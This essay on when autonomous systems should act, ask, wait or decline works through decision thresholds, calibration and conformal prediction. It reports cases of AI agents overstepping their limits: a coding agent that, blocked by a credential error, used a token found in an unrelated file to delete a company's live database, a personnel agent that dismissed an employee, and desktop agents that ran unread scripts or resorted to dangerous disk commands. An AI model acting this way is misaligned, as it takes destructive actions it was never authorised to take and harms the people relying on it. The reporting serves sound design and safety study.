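# When an autonomous system should act, ask, wait or decline: design under incomplete information, delayed feedback and ambiguous intent

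## The choice between acting, asking, waiting and declining

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own steps while carrying out a task, without a person approving each one. Examples include drones, automated vehicles and software agents. In a software agent, a large language model chooses a tool, which it can call to read a file, send an email or change a record, then receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. All of these systems eventually have to decide what to do next without knowing enough to be sure of the right choice.

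Researchers use the term "abstention" when a system withholds an action or an answer, whether it declines outright or asks first. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, applies the word to any refusal, request for clarification or withheld critical action where going ahead would give a result that is incorrect, harmful or without enough evidence behind it. A system can err by acting when it should have held back, called under-abstention, or by holding back when it should have acted, called over-abstention. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models covers both errors. The company does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, or to check in or ask questions more than a simple task requires.

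### The options at each step

A system in this position has more choices than going ahead or giving up, and it has them afresh at every step.

| Option | What the system does | What the option costs |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Takes the step that the task seems to call for | The damage, if the step is wrong |
| Verify | Checks the state of the world and changes nothing in it | Time, and the check may be out of date |
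| Ask | Puts a question to the user about what they want or permit | The user's attention, and the delay until a reply |
| Wait | Takes no step yet, because information is on its way | Delay, during which the situation may change |
| Defer | Leaves the decision to a person or another decision-maker | That person's time, and speed |
| Decline | Does not take the next action, and says so | The benefit of the action, if it was right |
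| Fall back | Does something else in its place, such as stopping, holding position or returning | Whatever can go wrong with the substitute |

Unlike acting, verifying does not change the environment. Liu and colleagues sort the 541 tools in their test environments into 246 that look something up, 119 that verify that a condition holds, and 176 that commit, meaning that they change the state of the environment. An agent with read-only tools can often learn a good deal before it risks anything.

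Asking and deferring both involve a person, but only deferring hands over the decision. When an agent asks which of two files the user meant, it still makes the decision to delete that file. After a deferral, the person who decides often has not followed the task, so *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a handoff to include the full context: what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet, and what the person now has to decide.

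Waiting makes sense only if new information will arrive. This may happen when a tool returns an unclear response or a change takes a while to show up. An agent that retries immediately in these cases may perform the same action twice.

Declining includes telling the user. Liu and colleagues do not count a silent halt as abstention, since it gives the user no signal to act on, and Anthropic asks Claude to be open that it is not helping, even when it does not share its reasons. Declining does not have to end the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing, and leaves the task open.

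Software that declines to act usually needs no separate fallback, because a record that nobody touches stays as it was. But a drone in the air that withholds its next manoeuvre must still hover, turn back or land, and any of these can be the wrong thing to do.

### What may be missing

A step can lack justification because the system is missing facts about the world, knowledge of what the person wants, or authorisation, which is permission for a specific action from someone entitled to give it.

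Sometimes an autonomous system lacks a fact that it can look up. For example, a user tells a travel agent program to cancel the outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The request is clear and the booking is the user's own, but the program does not know whether a window seat is available. It can check the airline's inventory before it cancels anything. Liu and colleagues observed leading models cancel first, find no suitable seat, and then report that the rebooking had failed.

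*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example of a request to "find me a shirt". The user hasn't specified a colour or size, and the agent can't learn the user's preference by searching the shop's catalogue. Matsnev argues that a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between two causes of uncertainty. An agent may report low confidence because many products look alike, in which case it should go ahead carefully, or because the request leaves the choice open, in which case it should ask.

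An agent may lack authorisation for an action that is otherwise appropriate. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a case from Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group that probes the company's systems for weaknesses, in which a manager asked a personnel agent for advice on an underperforming employee and the agent dismissed the employee. The facts may have supported a dismissal, and the manager might even have welcomed it, but the agent had no permission to carry it out.

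These should be kept apart because different sources settle them. A check can settle a fact, and the user may be the wrong person to ask because users misremember too. Only the user, or a good record of their preferences, can settle what they want. Authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it, who may not be the user. An employee can know exactly which payment they want made and have no right to make it. Matsnev's split does not cover missing authorisation, while Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian build a checkpoint for agents on a three-way division much like the one here.

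A single step can lack two of them at once. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them, when a credential problem stopped it. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the hosting company.

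When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it produced a text that describes both gaps. The passage in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes the factual gap, which was that the agent had guessed the deletion would stay within staging and had not verified it. The passage in Farrant (2026), *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, describes the missing authorisation: "you never asked me to delete anything". Live Science warns against taking such a confession for understanding, since a model generates text from patterns in its training data and in the conversation. The text is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, but its description of what the step lacked fits Crane's account of the events.

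### What sets an action apart from a wrong answer

A user who notices an error in a chatbot's answer can discard the answer, but an agent's action has already changed something by the time the user notices a mistake. In the flight example, the old reservation is gone, and telling the user that the rebooking failed does not restore it.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and an action's name is a poor guide to it. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be about as burdensome as the original error. The PocketOS deletion looked irreversible but turned out to be partly recoverable. Leib reports that Railway restored the data from off-site disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, although PocketOS still suffered about 30 hours of disruption. Railway also said that the agent had called an old interface that lacked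 the delayed deletion Railway used elsewhere, and that it has since added the delay there. The same command would have done less harm a week later, but an agent that goes only by the word "delete" could not tell the difference.

Agents work in sequences, so an unverified assumption at the second step becomes the basis for the third and fourth. Matsnev likewise describes how small early errors from misread requests and noisy observations carry through a task and end in a confidently wrong result. The consequences of a wrong action therefore include the steps that follow from it, some of which may be irreversible even if the original mistake was not.

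Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that proceeds despite missing information usually does so without logging the assumption it made or giving a person a chance to step in. How often this happens depends on the model. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing details without asking or saying so. Their example is a travel plan that assumes, without saying so, that the traveller has a car. Someone who depends on public transport may book a room based on that plan before finding out.

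Wrong answers can also cause harm, so Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian go a little far in holding that they differ from wrong actions in kind and not merely in severity. The travel plan is only an answer, but it can still make somebody lose a hotel booking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists among its errors an incorrect medication dose, which does harm if the reader follows it. But a person reads an answer before acting on it and may catch the mistake. When an agent acts directly, nobody makes that check unless the system brings a person back in by asking or deferring.

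An unstated assumption is not always a fault. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it expects models working as agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A system that asked about every small gap would be useless, but it is hard to tell which gaps matter.

### Refusing harmful requests, and being unable to act

Refusing to help with a violent attack is a different problem from holding back because a request is unclear. OpenAI treats harmful instructions as one category of risk and misunderstood tasks as part of another. Its example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". A useful test is whether learning more about what the user wants would lead the system to act. In the desktop case, one sentence from the user would be enough, whereas with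 a harmful request, greater certainty about what the user wants only strengthens the case for refusing.

An instruction that no filter for harmful requests would stop can also cause harm. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, built a set of 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies up files in the current folder, which contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran one without opening it, which deleted every file. They could have read both scripts first without changing anything on the machine. Shayegani and colleagues attribute such cases to a tendency to focus on how to do a task ahead of whether to do it.

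Inability looks simpler to handle, because neither asking a question nor getting permission would enable the system to carry out the instruction. If an instruction is beyond the assistant's capabilities, OpenAI wants it to say so and then do whatever else it can. Liu and colleagues include a lack of suitable tools among their eight reasons to abstain. The 17 models they tested handled it better than any of the other seven, which suggests that a missing tool is easier to notice than a missing justification.

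The two problems occur together when an agent tries to work around an obstacle. Another task from Shayegani and colleagues asks for a swap partition (disk space that a computer uses as overflow memory) of 20,000 gigabytes, far more than the disk holds. Agents that failed through the ordinary menus then tried low-level disk commands, and sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. The original request was harmless because it was impossible, but each workaround was a new action that was possible and quite dangerous, and it needed its own justification.

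### Probability, expected value and expected loss

The options can be compared by expected value, which is the average result an option would bring over many similar cases. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an outcome is. A probability of 0.8 means the outcome would occur in about 80 of every 100 similar cases.

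Suppose an agent can buy a non-refundable train ticket for a meeting. If the meeting goes ahead, buying now saves 50 compared with buying later. If someone calls the meeting off, the ticket is a loss of 100. With a probability of 0.8 that the meeting takes place, the expected value of buying now is

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 40 − 20 = 20.

Buying has an expected value of 20 and not buying yet has an expected value of 0, so buying is better on average, although each purchase either brings in 50 or loses 100.

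Expected loss is the same kind of average, taken over the losses from mistakes, and it depends on which mistakes are counted. Buying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Not buying forgoes a saving of 50 if the meeting goes ahead, which has a probability of 0.8, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 50 = 40. Buying is better by 20, as before. A designer who counts only the harm from wrong actions will calculate that holding back has no expected loss and build a system that declines too much, and the calculations will appear to support that choice.

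The action threshold is the probability of being right above which acting has a higher expected value than the best alternative. This calculation depends on the probabilities used, and a system's stated confidence can serve as one only if it is calibrated. For example, about 90% of the claims it holds with 90% confidence should be true.

### A database and a drone

A developer tells a software agent to delete "the old staging database". The agent has looked through the account and found a candidate. Any of the three gaps may be open. Another team may still be using that database, the developer may have had a different one in mind, or the developer may have no right to delete it. The payoffs, invented for the purpose, are these:

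| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes the right database | +10 |
| The agent deletes the wrong database | −190 |
| The agent declines | 0 |
| The agent asks first | −2, plus the value of whatever it does next |

The unit is arbitrary, since multiplying every figure by the same positive number would not change the order of the options. Deleting the right candidate brings a modest benefit, such as lower storage charges and a tidier account. Deleting the wrong one loses data and interrupts a service, and 190 would be too high for a host that delays deletions and too low for a company with no backups. The 2 for a question covers interrupting the developer and waiting for a reply. Declining is set at 0 because it changes nothing, though the agent forgoes 10 if the candidate was the right one.

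The other system is a drone that inspects a structure such as a bridge, while an operator on the ground receives its pictures and sends it instructions over a radio link. Suppose the link fails just as the drone comes upon a crane that was not in the flight plan. The drone can no longer ask the operator or leave the decision to them. It can continue, hover in case the link returns, fly back or land. Hovering drains the battery it needs for the flight home, so it can wait only for a limited time.

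The drone's payoffs are harder to quantify. A finished inspection is worth the most, a return with half the pictures means a second visit, and a collision destroys the aircraft and may injure somebody below. The operator may also be about to regain contact, in which case a hasty landing wastes the flight. The drone has no equivalent of the database agent's option to decline, which changes nothing and has a value of 0.

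## How sure a system must be before it acts

How sure the database agent must be before it deletes its candidate depends on the gain G from a right deletion and the loss L from a wrong one. In the example, G is 10 and L is 190. Let p be the probability that deleting the candidate is right, and assume for now that declining has a value of 0.

### Deriving the threshold

If the agent deletes the candidate, it gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. The expected value of acting is

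pG − (1 − p)L.

Acting is better than declining whenever this is above 0. Multiplying out the bracket gives pG + pL − L > 0, and moving L to the other side gives p(G + L) > L. The agent should therefore act when

p > L / (G + L).

With the example's figures, the threshold is 190 / (10 + 190) = 0.95. Counting cases gives the same threshold. Of 20 deletions at a probability of 0.95, about 19 are right and gain 190 in total, and the one wrong deletion loses 190. At a probability of 0.90, about 18 are right and two are wrong, so the deletions gain 180 and lose 380.

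The threshold depends only on the ratio of L, the harm from a mistake, to G, the benefit of a success. If they are equal, the agent should act when its probability of being right is above 0.5. If L is nine times G, the threshold is 0.9, and at 99 times it is 0.99. A fixed rule such as "act when 90% sure" is therefore right only when L is nine times G. It is too strict for reformatting a document that the user can restore with one click, and too lax for deleting data that has no backup.

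The agent must be right about the facts, the developer's meaning and the permission to delete, so the probability also has to cover all three together. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of each and the three are independent. The probability that all of them hold is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94, which is below the threshold even though none of the three looks doubtful.

### When declining has a cost

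Doing nothing is not always safe, but the calculation so far treats it as the safe default by giving declining a value of 0.

Suppose instead that the account has run out of storage, and that tonight's backups of other databases will fail unless the agent frees some space. Deleting either database would free enough. If the failed backups cost D, declining is worth −D, and acting is better when pG − (1 − p)L > −D. Solving for p as before gives

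p > (L − D) / (G + L).

With D = 20, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 170 / 200 = 0.85. At a probability of 0.90, deleting has an expected value of −10 and declining has a value of −20. Deleting is the better option, but an agent whose designer left out D would decline because 0.90 is below its threshold of 0.95.

This formula holds only if even a wrong deletion avoids the harm of declining, D, and often it doesn't. If the old staging database is exposing customer records to the internet, deleting some other database leaves them exposed, so a wrong deletion does L + D of harm. The threshold is then L / (G + L + D) = 190 / 220, or about 0.86. The difference is small here, but it grows with D.

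For the drone, D can be large. With the same G and L, suppose hovering until the battery is empty costs 150, because the aircraft then falls. The threshold for flying back becomes 40 / 200 = 0.20. A drone that waited to be 95% sure of a clear route would usually run out of battery and fall first. A good fallback lets a system be more cautious. If the drone can land in a field below at a cost of 30, D drops to 30, because the comparison is always with the best alternative, and the threshold for flying back rises to 0.80.

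Doing nothing is therefore a safe default only where D is close to zero, as it is for most records that can sit untouched for another day. Declining also has drawbacks in classifiers that can leave some inputs unclassified. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that someone typically has to process the declined items by a slower method, such as by hand, and that a system which declines more often also discards more correct answers.

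### Adding a question

The agent can also ask the developer, "Is this the one?" Suppose asking subtracts c = 2 from the payoff, the developer always answers truthfully, and the agent deletes nothing if the answer is no. Asking then gains G with probability p and never loses L, so its expected value is pG − c. Real questions can go unanswered, which changes this result.

Asking is better than declining when pG − c > 0, which means

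p > c / G = 2 / 10 = 0.20.

Asking is better than acting when pG − c > pG − (1 − p)L. The gain is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving (1 − p)L > c, which means

p < 1 − c / L = 1 − 2 / 190, or about 0.989.

The agent should decline if the probability is below 0.20, ask if it is between 0.20 and 0.989, and delete without asking if it is above 0.989.

| Probability that the candidate is right | Value of deleting | Value of asking | Value of declining | Best option |
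|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −170 | −1 | 0 | Decline |
| 0.50 | −90 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.90 | −10 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 4 | 7.7 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 9 | 7.95 | 0 | Delete |

Being able to ask raises the probability required for acting from 0.95 to 0.989. At a probability of 0.97, an agent should delete if it can't reach anyone, since the expected value is positive, but it should ask if it can reach the developer. Asking lowers the payoff by 2 but removes a 3% chance of losing 190, which is an expected loss of 5.7.

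Being able to ask also removes much of the reason to act in a hurry. In the full storage account example, where D = 20, suppose the developer can reply before the backups start. Asking is then better than declining when the agent's confidence is above c / (G + D), which is about 0.07, and better than acting when it is below 1 − c / (L − D), which is about 0.988. The failed backups lowered the threshold for acting to 0.85 when the agent could not ask, but they barely lower it when the agent can. They also make it worthwhile to ask about much less likely candidates.

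The lower edge of the band depends on the kind of question the agent asks. A yes-or-no question about an unlikely candidate will usually get a "no", and nothing will be deleted. If the agent asked which database the developer meant and could then delete that one, the answer would be useful even when the agent's own guess was poor.

### Where these thresholds come from

Letting a machine decline to decide began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered characters corrupted by worn printing or electrical noise. He assigned weights to the consequences of the system's decisions and looked for the design with the lowest expected risk. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. In *On optimum recognition error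 and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

Researchers call this Chow's rule. The system calculates the probability of each class and rejects the item if the highest is below a threshold. In the usual version, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so the system should answer when its highest probability is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. This is the formula for a refusal that carries a penalty, with G = 0, L = 1 and D = c. With two classes and c of 0.5 or more, the system never has a reason to reject, because one class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

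Later work has relaxed the assumption of fixed penalties. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection penalty that varies by case, so the threshold varies too. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that when two kinds of error have different penalties, each needs its own rejection threshold. This applies to an agent that can delete or restart a database, since a mistaken restart does far less harm than a mistaken deletion. The rule is still a starting point for current research, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses it as the standard of optimal rejection. However, the rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are correct.

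Weather forecasting has a version of this called the cost-loss model. If protection costs C and bad weather would cause a loss of L without it, protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather is above C / L. The upper edge of the question band comes from the same calculation. The agent gives up 2 by asking in order to avoid a possible loss of 190, which is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong is above 2 / 190, or about 1%.

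Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program that used these three bands. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a classifier that Horvitz initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

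Horvitz derives the thresholds from four values: acting or not acting when the user wants the service, and acting or not acting when they don't. The expected values of acting and not acting are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and they cross at the action threshold. Asking adds a third line. Asking is typically better than acting when the user doesn't want the service and worse when they do, so it can be the best choice between the points where its line crosses the other two.

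The thresholds can change with the situation because any of the values can. If the user is in a rush, failing to help is worse, so the threshold for acting falls. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more disruptive, so the threshold rises. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of what the user is reading. Horvitz tested when people wanted the service to appear, but he doesn't report comparing these thresholds with a simpler rule. The paper is therefore better evidence that designers can build such a system than that users benefit from it.

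### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the system learns something before it chooses. With a perfect answer, the database agent deletes when the candidate is right and does nothing when it is wrong, for an expected value of pG. Without the answer, the agent has to choose whichever of deleting and declining has the higher expected value.

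At a probability of 0.50, the agent would decline without the answer and get 0. With the answer it gets 5 on average, so the answer is worth 5. At 0.97, the agent would delete without the answer, for an expected value of 4. With the answer it gets 9.7 on average, so the answer is worth 5.7. In general, a perfect answer is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. Asking is worthwhile when that amount is above c, which again gives the edges of 0.20 and 0.989.

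An answer is most valuable at a probability of 0.95, where its value is 9.5. Deleting and declining look equally good there, so the answer has the most influence on what the agent does. An answer is less useful at 0.50, even though the agent knows least about whether the candidate is right, because deleting is clearly a bad idea and the agent would avoid the large loss without help. If asking reduces the payoff by more than 9.5, it isn't worth doing at any probability.

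Information that cannot change a system's choice is useless, however accurate it is. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2. Once the system knows that the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, it should answer, and finding out whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference. An agent can waste a lot of effort gathering such information. If its probability starts at 0.50 and a series of file searches could only move it to somewhere between 0.30 and 0.80, it should ask the developer in every case, so the searches only delay the question.

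Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to whole tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They argue that estimating how likely a run is to fail is less useful than knowing whether the agent's behaviour at that point would change the outcome.

A quick check can be worth making even if its result isn't conclusive. Say the agent puts the probability that it has found the right database at 0.90, and it can read the log of recent connections. The right database would show no connections 90% of the time, and a wrong one only 5% of the time. If the log is empty, which happens in 81.5% of cases, the probability rises to about 0.994 and the agent can delete the database without asking. If the log shows connections, which happens in the other 18.5%, the probability falls to about 0.49 and the agent should ask the developer. Reading the log first has an expected value of 7.68,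 compared with 7 for asking straight away, so the check is worth up to 0.68. However, an empty log doesn't show whether the agent has permission to delete the database.

### Objections to calculating a threshold

Nobody can put an exact number on the harm of a wrong deletion, let alone on a user's irritation at an unnecessary question, but rough figures are often enough. Doubling L to 380 raises the basic threshold from 0.95 to about 0.974, and halving it to 95 lowers the threshold to about 0.905. An agent at 0.70 should hold back under all three figures, and one at 0.99 should act under all three if it cannot ask. A more exact figure matters only when the agent's confidence is close to the threshold.

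Designers can also set the threshold without first estimating how good or bad each outcome is. Users of LookOut, for example, could enter its two thresholds directly. Horvitz observes that any threshold still implies judgments about the outcomes, and a team can use these to check a number picked by feel. If it chose 0.99, it can ask whether a wrong action is really 99 times as bad as a right one is good.

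Another way round the problem is to limit how often the system asks. In 1957 Chow proposed minimising the error rate for a given rate of rejection, and Fumera and colleagues describe users who want the highest accuracy with rejections below some maximum. A company whose staff can answer 30 questions a day could set the bar so that its agents ask about 30. This is practical, but it ties the bar to the number of staff rather than to the possible damage. On a day with 60 dangerous steps, the agents would take about half of them without asking.

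Another objection is that some harms should not be traded for gains at all. The formula combines all gains and losses, so a large enough gain can justify any loss, even if the developer gets the gain and the loss falls on customers who never agreed to the risk. Setting a very large loss L doesn't fully solve this. With a gain G of 10 and L of 1,000,000, the threshold is about 0.99999, and a system that reports 0.999999 confidence will still act. The formula also handles permission badly, because an unauthorised deletion is still unauthorised even if it turns out to be useful.

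A system can apply prohibitions first and compare expected values only among the options that remain. For example, an agent could be forbidden to delete live data without a named person's approval, however confident it is. This works well when the rule prohibits an action that the system can recognise, but less well when it prohibits an outcome. Every drone flight has some small chance of injuring somebody, so a ban on any chance of injury would ground all drones, and a ban on "too high" a chance would require a threshold again. Nor would a ban help a drone choose between flying on and landing if both put people at risk. Prohibitions can therefore replace the calculation for a short list of actions, but the system still needs another way to decide about the rest.

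The formula also deals with one step at a time, while errors build up over many. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 0.36. To reach 0.95 for the whole task, each step would need about 0.997. But errors are rarely independent. In runs of up to 50 steps on four models, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps are correlated, and they show that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated over the run. If all 20 steps rest on one reading of the request, and only that reading can be wrong, the chance of success is 0.95, so a designer who multiplies the probabilities for single steps may be far off.

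This calls more for counting later losses than for changing the formula. If the agent would go on to rebuild other systems around the wrong deletion, losing a further 200, then L is 390 and the basic threshold is 0.975. Steps that only look something up can have a much lower threshold, provided that a later check would catch a mistake before the agent relies on it. Asking before all 20 steps would lose 40, four times what the deletion is worth.

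## When the system's probabilities cannot be trusted

The database agent's threshold of 0.95 is useful only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it reports 96% confidence in each of a group of candidates but is right about only 80% of them. Each deletion then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 190 = −30, but the agent keeps deleting because 0.96 is above its threshold.

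### Measuring calibration

To check whether an agent is calibrated, a tester needs its stated confidence in many claims and a record of which were true. The most common measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups the claims by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

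Suppose an agent made 60 claims at 0.96 confidence, of which 48 were true, and 40 claims at 0.70, of which 28 were true. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.16 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.16, or about 0.10. This average understates the problem because the whole gap comes from the high-confidence claims, which are the ones the agent would act on.

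Lin and colleagues note that how a tester draws the groups can change the error enough to alter which of two methods looks better. The Brier score needs no groups. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence, so lower is better. The agent above scores 0.195. An agent that reported 0.76, the overall share of true claims, every time would score better, at 0.182, and be perfectly calibrated. But its confidence would never reach 0.95, so it would never delete anything. Confidence also has to be higher for true claims than for false ones, or it can't help an agent choose between them.

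### Confidence over many steps

Most research on the confidence of language models deals with single answers. Lin and colleagues review this research and cite evidence that large models are roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably, and that further training on human feedback can make the models more overconfident and their stated confidence less reliable.

An agent's confidence can be calibrated for each step but not for the whole run. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that takes two steps, both decided by the same toss of a fair coin. A confidence of 0.5 is correct for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the run. But the true chance of completing the run is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

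They therefore score several checkpoints separately, comparing the agent's confidence at each one with whether the whole task succeeded. In three experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, because earlier underconfidence can offset it. An agent that searches first and deletes last therefore takes its riskiest step when its confidence may be least reliable.

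One study of four models can't show that all agents behave this way, and a score that doesn't consistently beat a simple baseline may still help on some tasks. But a designer should not assume that an agent's confidence is as reliable at step 40 as it was at step 2. Some uncertainty also lies outside the model. If a tool returns an out-of-date list of databases, examining the model won't reveal the mistake.

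### Conformal prediction and the KnowNo robot

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can work even with badly calibrated scores. It replaces a single best answer with a list of plausible ones, long enough to include the right answer at a rate the user chooses. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

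In one example, a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model generates four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. KnowNo then presents the five options to the model as a multiple-choice question, and the probability the model gives to each letter becomes that option's score.

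KnowNo gets its cut-off from 400 example scenarios in which the right option is known. For a target success rate of 85%, it sets the cut-off so that the right option scores at or above it in about 85% of the examples, with a small allowance for sampling error. If the cut-off is 0.10 and the plastic bowl scores 0.60 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks the person to choose. If the plastic bowl scores 0.93 and nothing else reaches 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

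The right option will then be on the list in at least 85% of new scenarios. If the person always picks it when it is there, the robot also chooses the right step at least that often. This holds however poor the model's scores are, because a worse model produces longer lists and the robot asks more often. In tests by Ren and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. It still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% when using Google's PaLM-2L.

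For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treats each whole task as one example and uses the lowest score the right option received at any step. This avoids multiplying confidences that depend on one another. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw scores until they reached a set total, completed 72% and asked at 72% of the steps. Without help, the robot completed 38%.

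The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the step it chooses. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target.

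A success rate of 95% over all scenarios can also hide a much lower rate when the robot acts alone. Suppose it asks in 80 of 100 scenarios and gets all of them right with the person's help. The five permitted failures could then all be among the other 20, where the robot would be right only 75% of the time. That is far below the database agent's threshold for deleting. A designer therefore has to measure success separately for the steps the system takes without asking.

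Ren and colleagues wanted later versions of KnowNo to cover errors in perception and mistakes by the person helping. Three years later, Lin and colleagues still list dependence between steps as a limitation of conformal prediction for agents, because an agent's earlier actions change the situations it meets later. KnowNo avoids this problem by using whole tasks as examples, but only as long as new tasks resemble those examples.

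### Choosing when only a range is justified

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If a team has checked 150 similar cases and the database agent was right in 145 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate p runs from about 0.92 to 0.99. The expected value of deleting is 200p − 190, so it could range from −6 to +8. Several rules exist for choosing an action in this situation, and they give different answers.

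| Option | Value if p = 0.92 | Value if p = 0.99 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −6 | +8 | 6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Deleting could be worth −6 and declining is always worth 0, so the agent declines.

Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. If p is 0.92, deleting is 6 worse than declining. If p is 0.99, declining is 8 worse than deleting. The agent therefore deletes the database, since its largest possible regret is 6 rather than 8. This choice is sensitive to the ends of the range. If the lower end were 0.90, deleting could be 10 worse than declining, and the agent would decline.

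Under Bewley's rule, after the economist Truman Bewley, an agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. If nothing happens until the agent acts, declining is the status quo, and the agent declines because deleting is worse at 0.92. If a scheduled job will delete the database at midnight unless the agent cancels it, deletion is the status quo, and the agent lets the job run because cancelling is worse at 0.99. Whoever set up the schedule has therefore decided the outcome, even though the database and the probabilities are the same in both cases.

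Maximin can be a poor choice for a cautious system when every option is dangerous. In the drone example, hovering until the battery is empty is worth −150. If the probability of a clear route home is between 0.15 and 0.60, flying back is worth between −160 and −70. A drone using maximin hovers and falls, accepting a certain −150 to avoid a worst case of −160. A drone using minimax regret flies back, because flying is at most 10 worse than hovering and could be 80 better.

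Once the agent can ask a question, the rules all lead to the same choice in the database example, which is to ask. If asking lowers the payoff by 2 and the answer is truthful, asking is worth between 7.2 and 7.9. It has the best worst case, a maximum regret of 0.1, and a higher value than declining at every probability in the range. Being able to ask can therefore matter more than the choice of rule.

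### The cost of never acting

An agent that holds back whenever a loss is possible may never find out that it was being too careful. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tests this with a simulation. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and Dan Pandori, who posted the essay, reports reproducing the results. The essay is part of a debate about "clueless" altruists, who can't tell whether their actions do good or harm in the long run, but the problem it simulates is more general.

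Each simulated agent makes 500 choices between a safe option worth 0 and ten options of unknown value, about half of them harmful. It gets noisy feedback on each option it tries. One agent starts with a range of −1.5 to +1.5 for the average value of every unknown option, and tries an option only when the bottom of that option's range is above 0. It never tried one in any of 300 runs, because every range started with its bottom below 0 and only trying an option could narrow its range.

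A second agent had the same ranges but picked at random among the options that no other option clearly beat. Its choices narrowed from eleven options to one, and it earned about 670 on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 661 or so earned by an agent that used single probabilities. The first agent was held back because it treated inaction as the status quo, much as Bewley's rule would, and not by its doubts alone, which the second agent shared.

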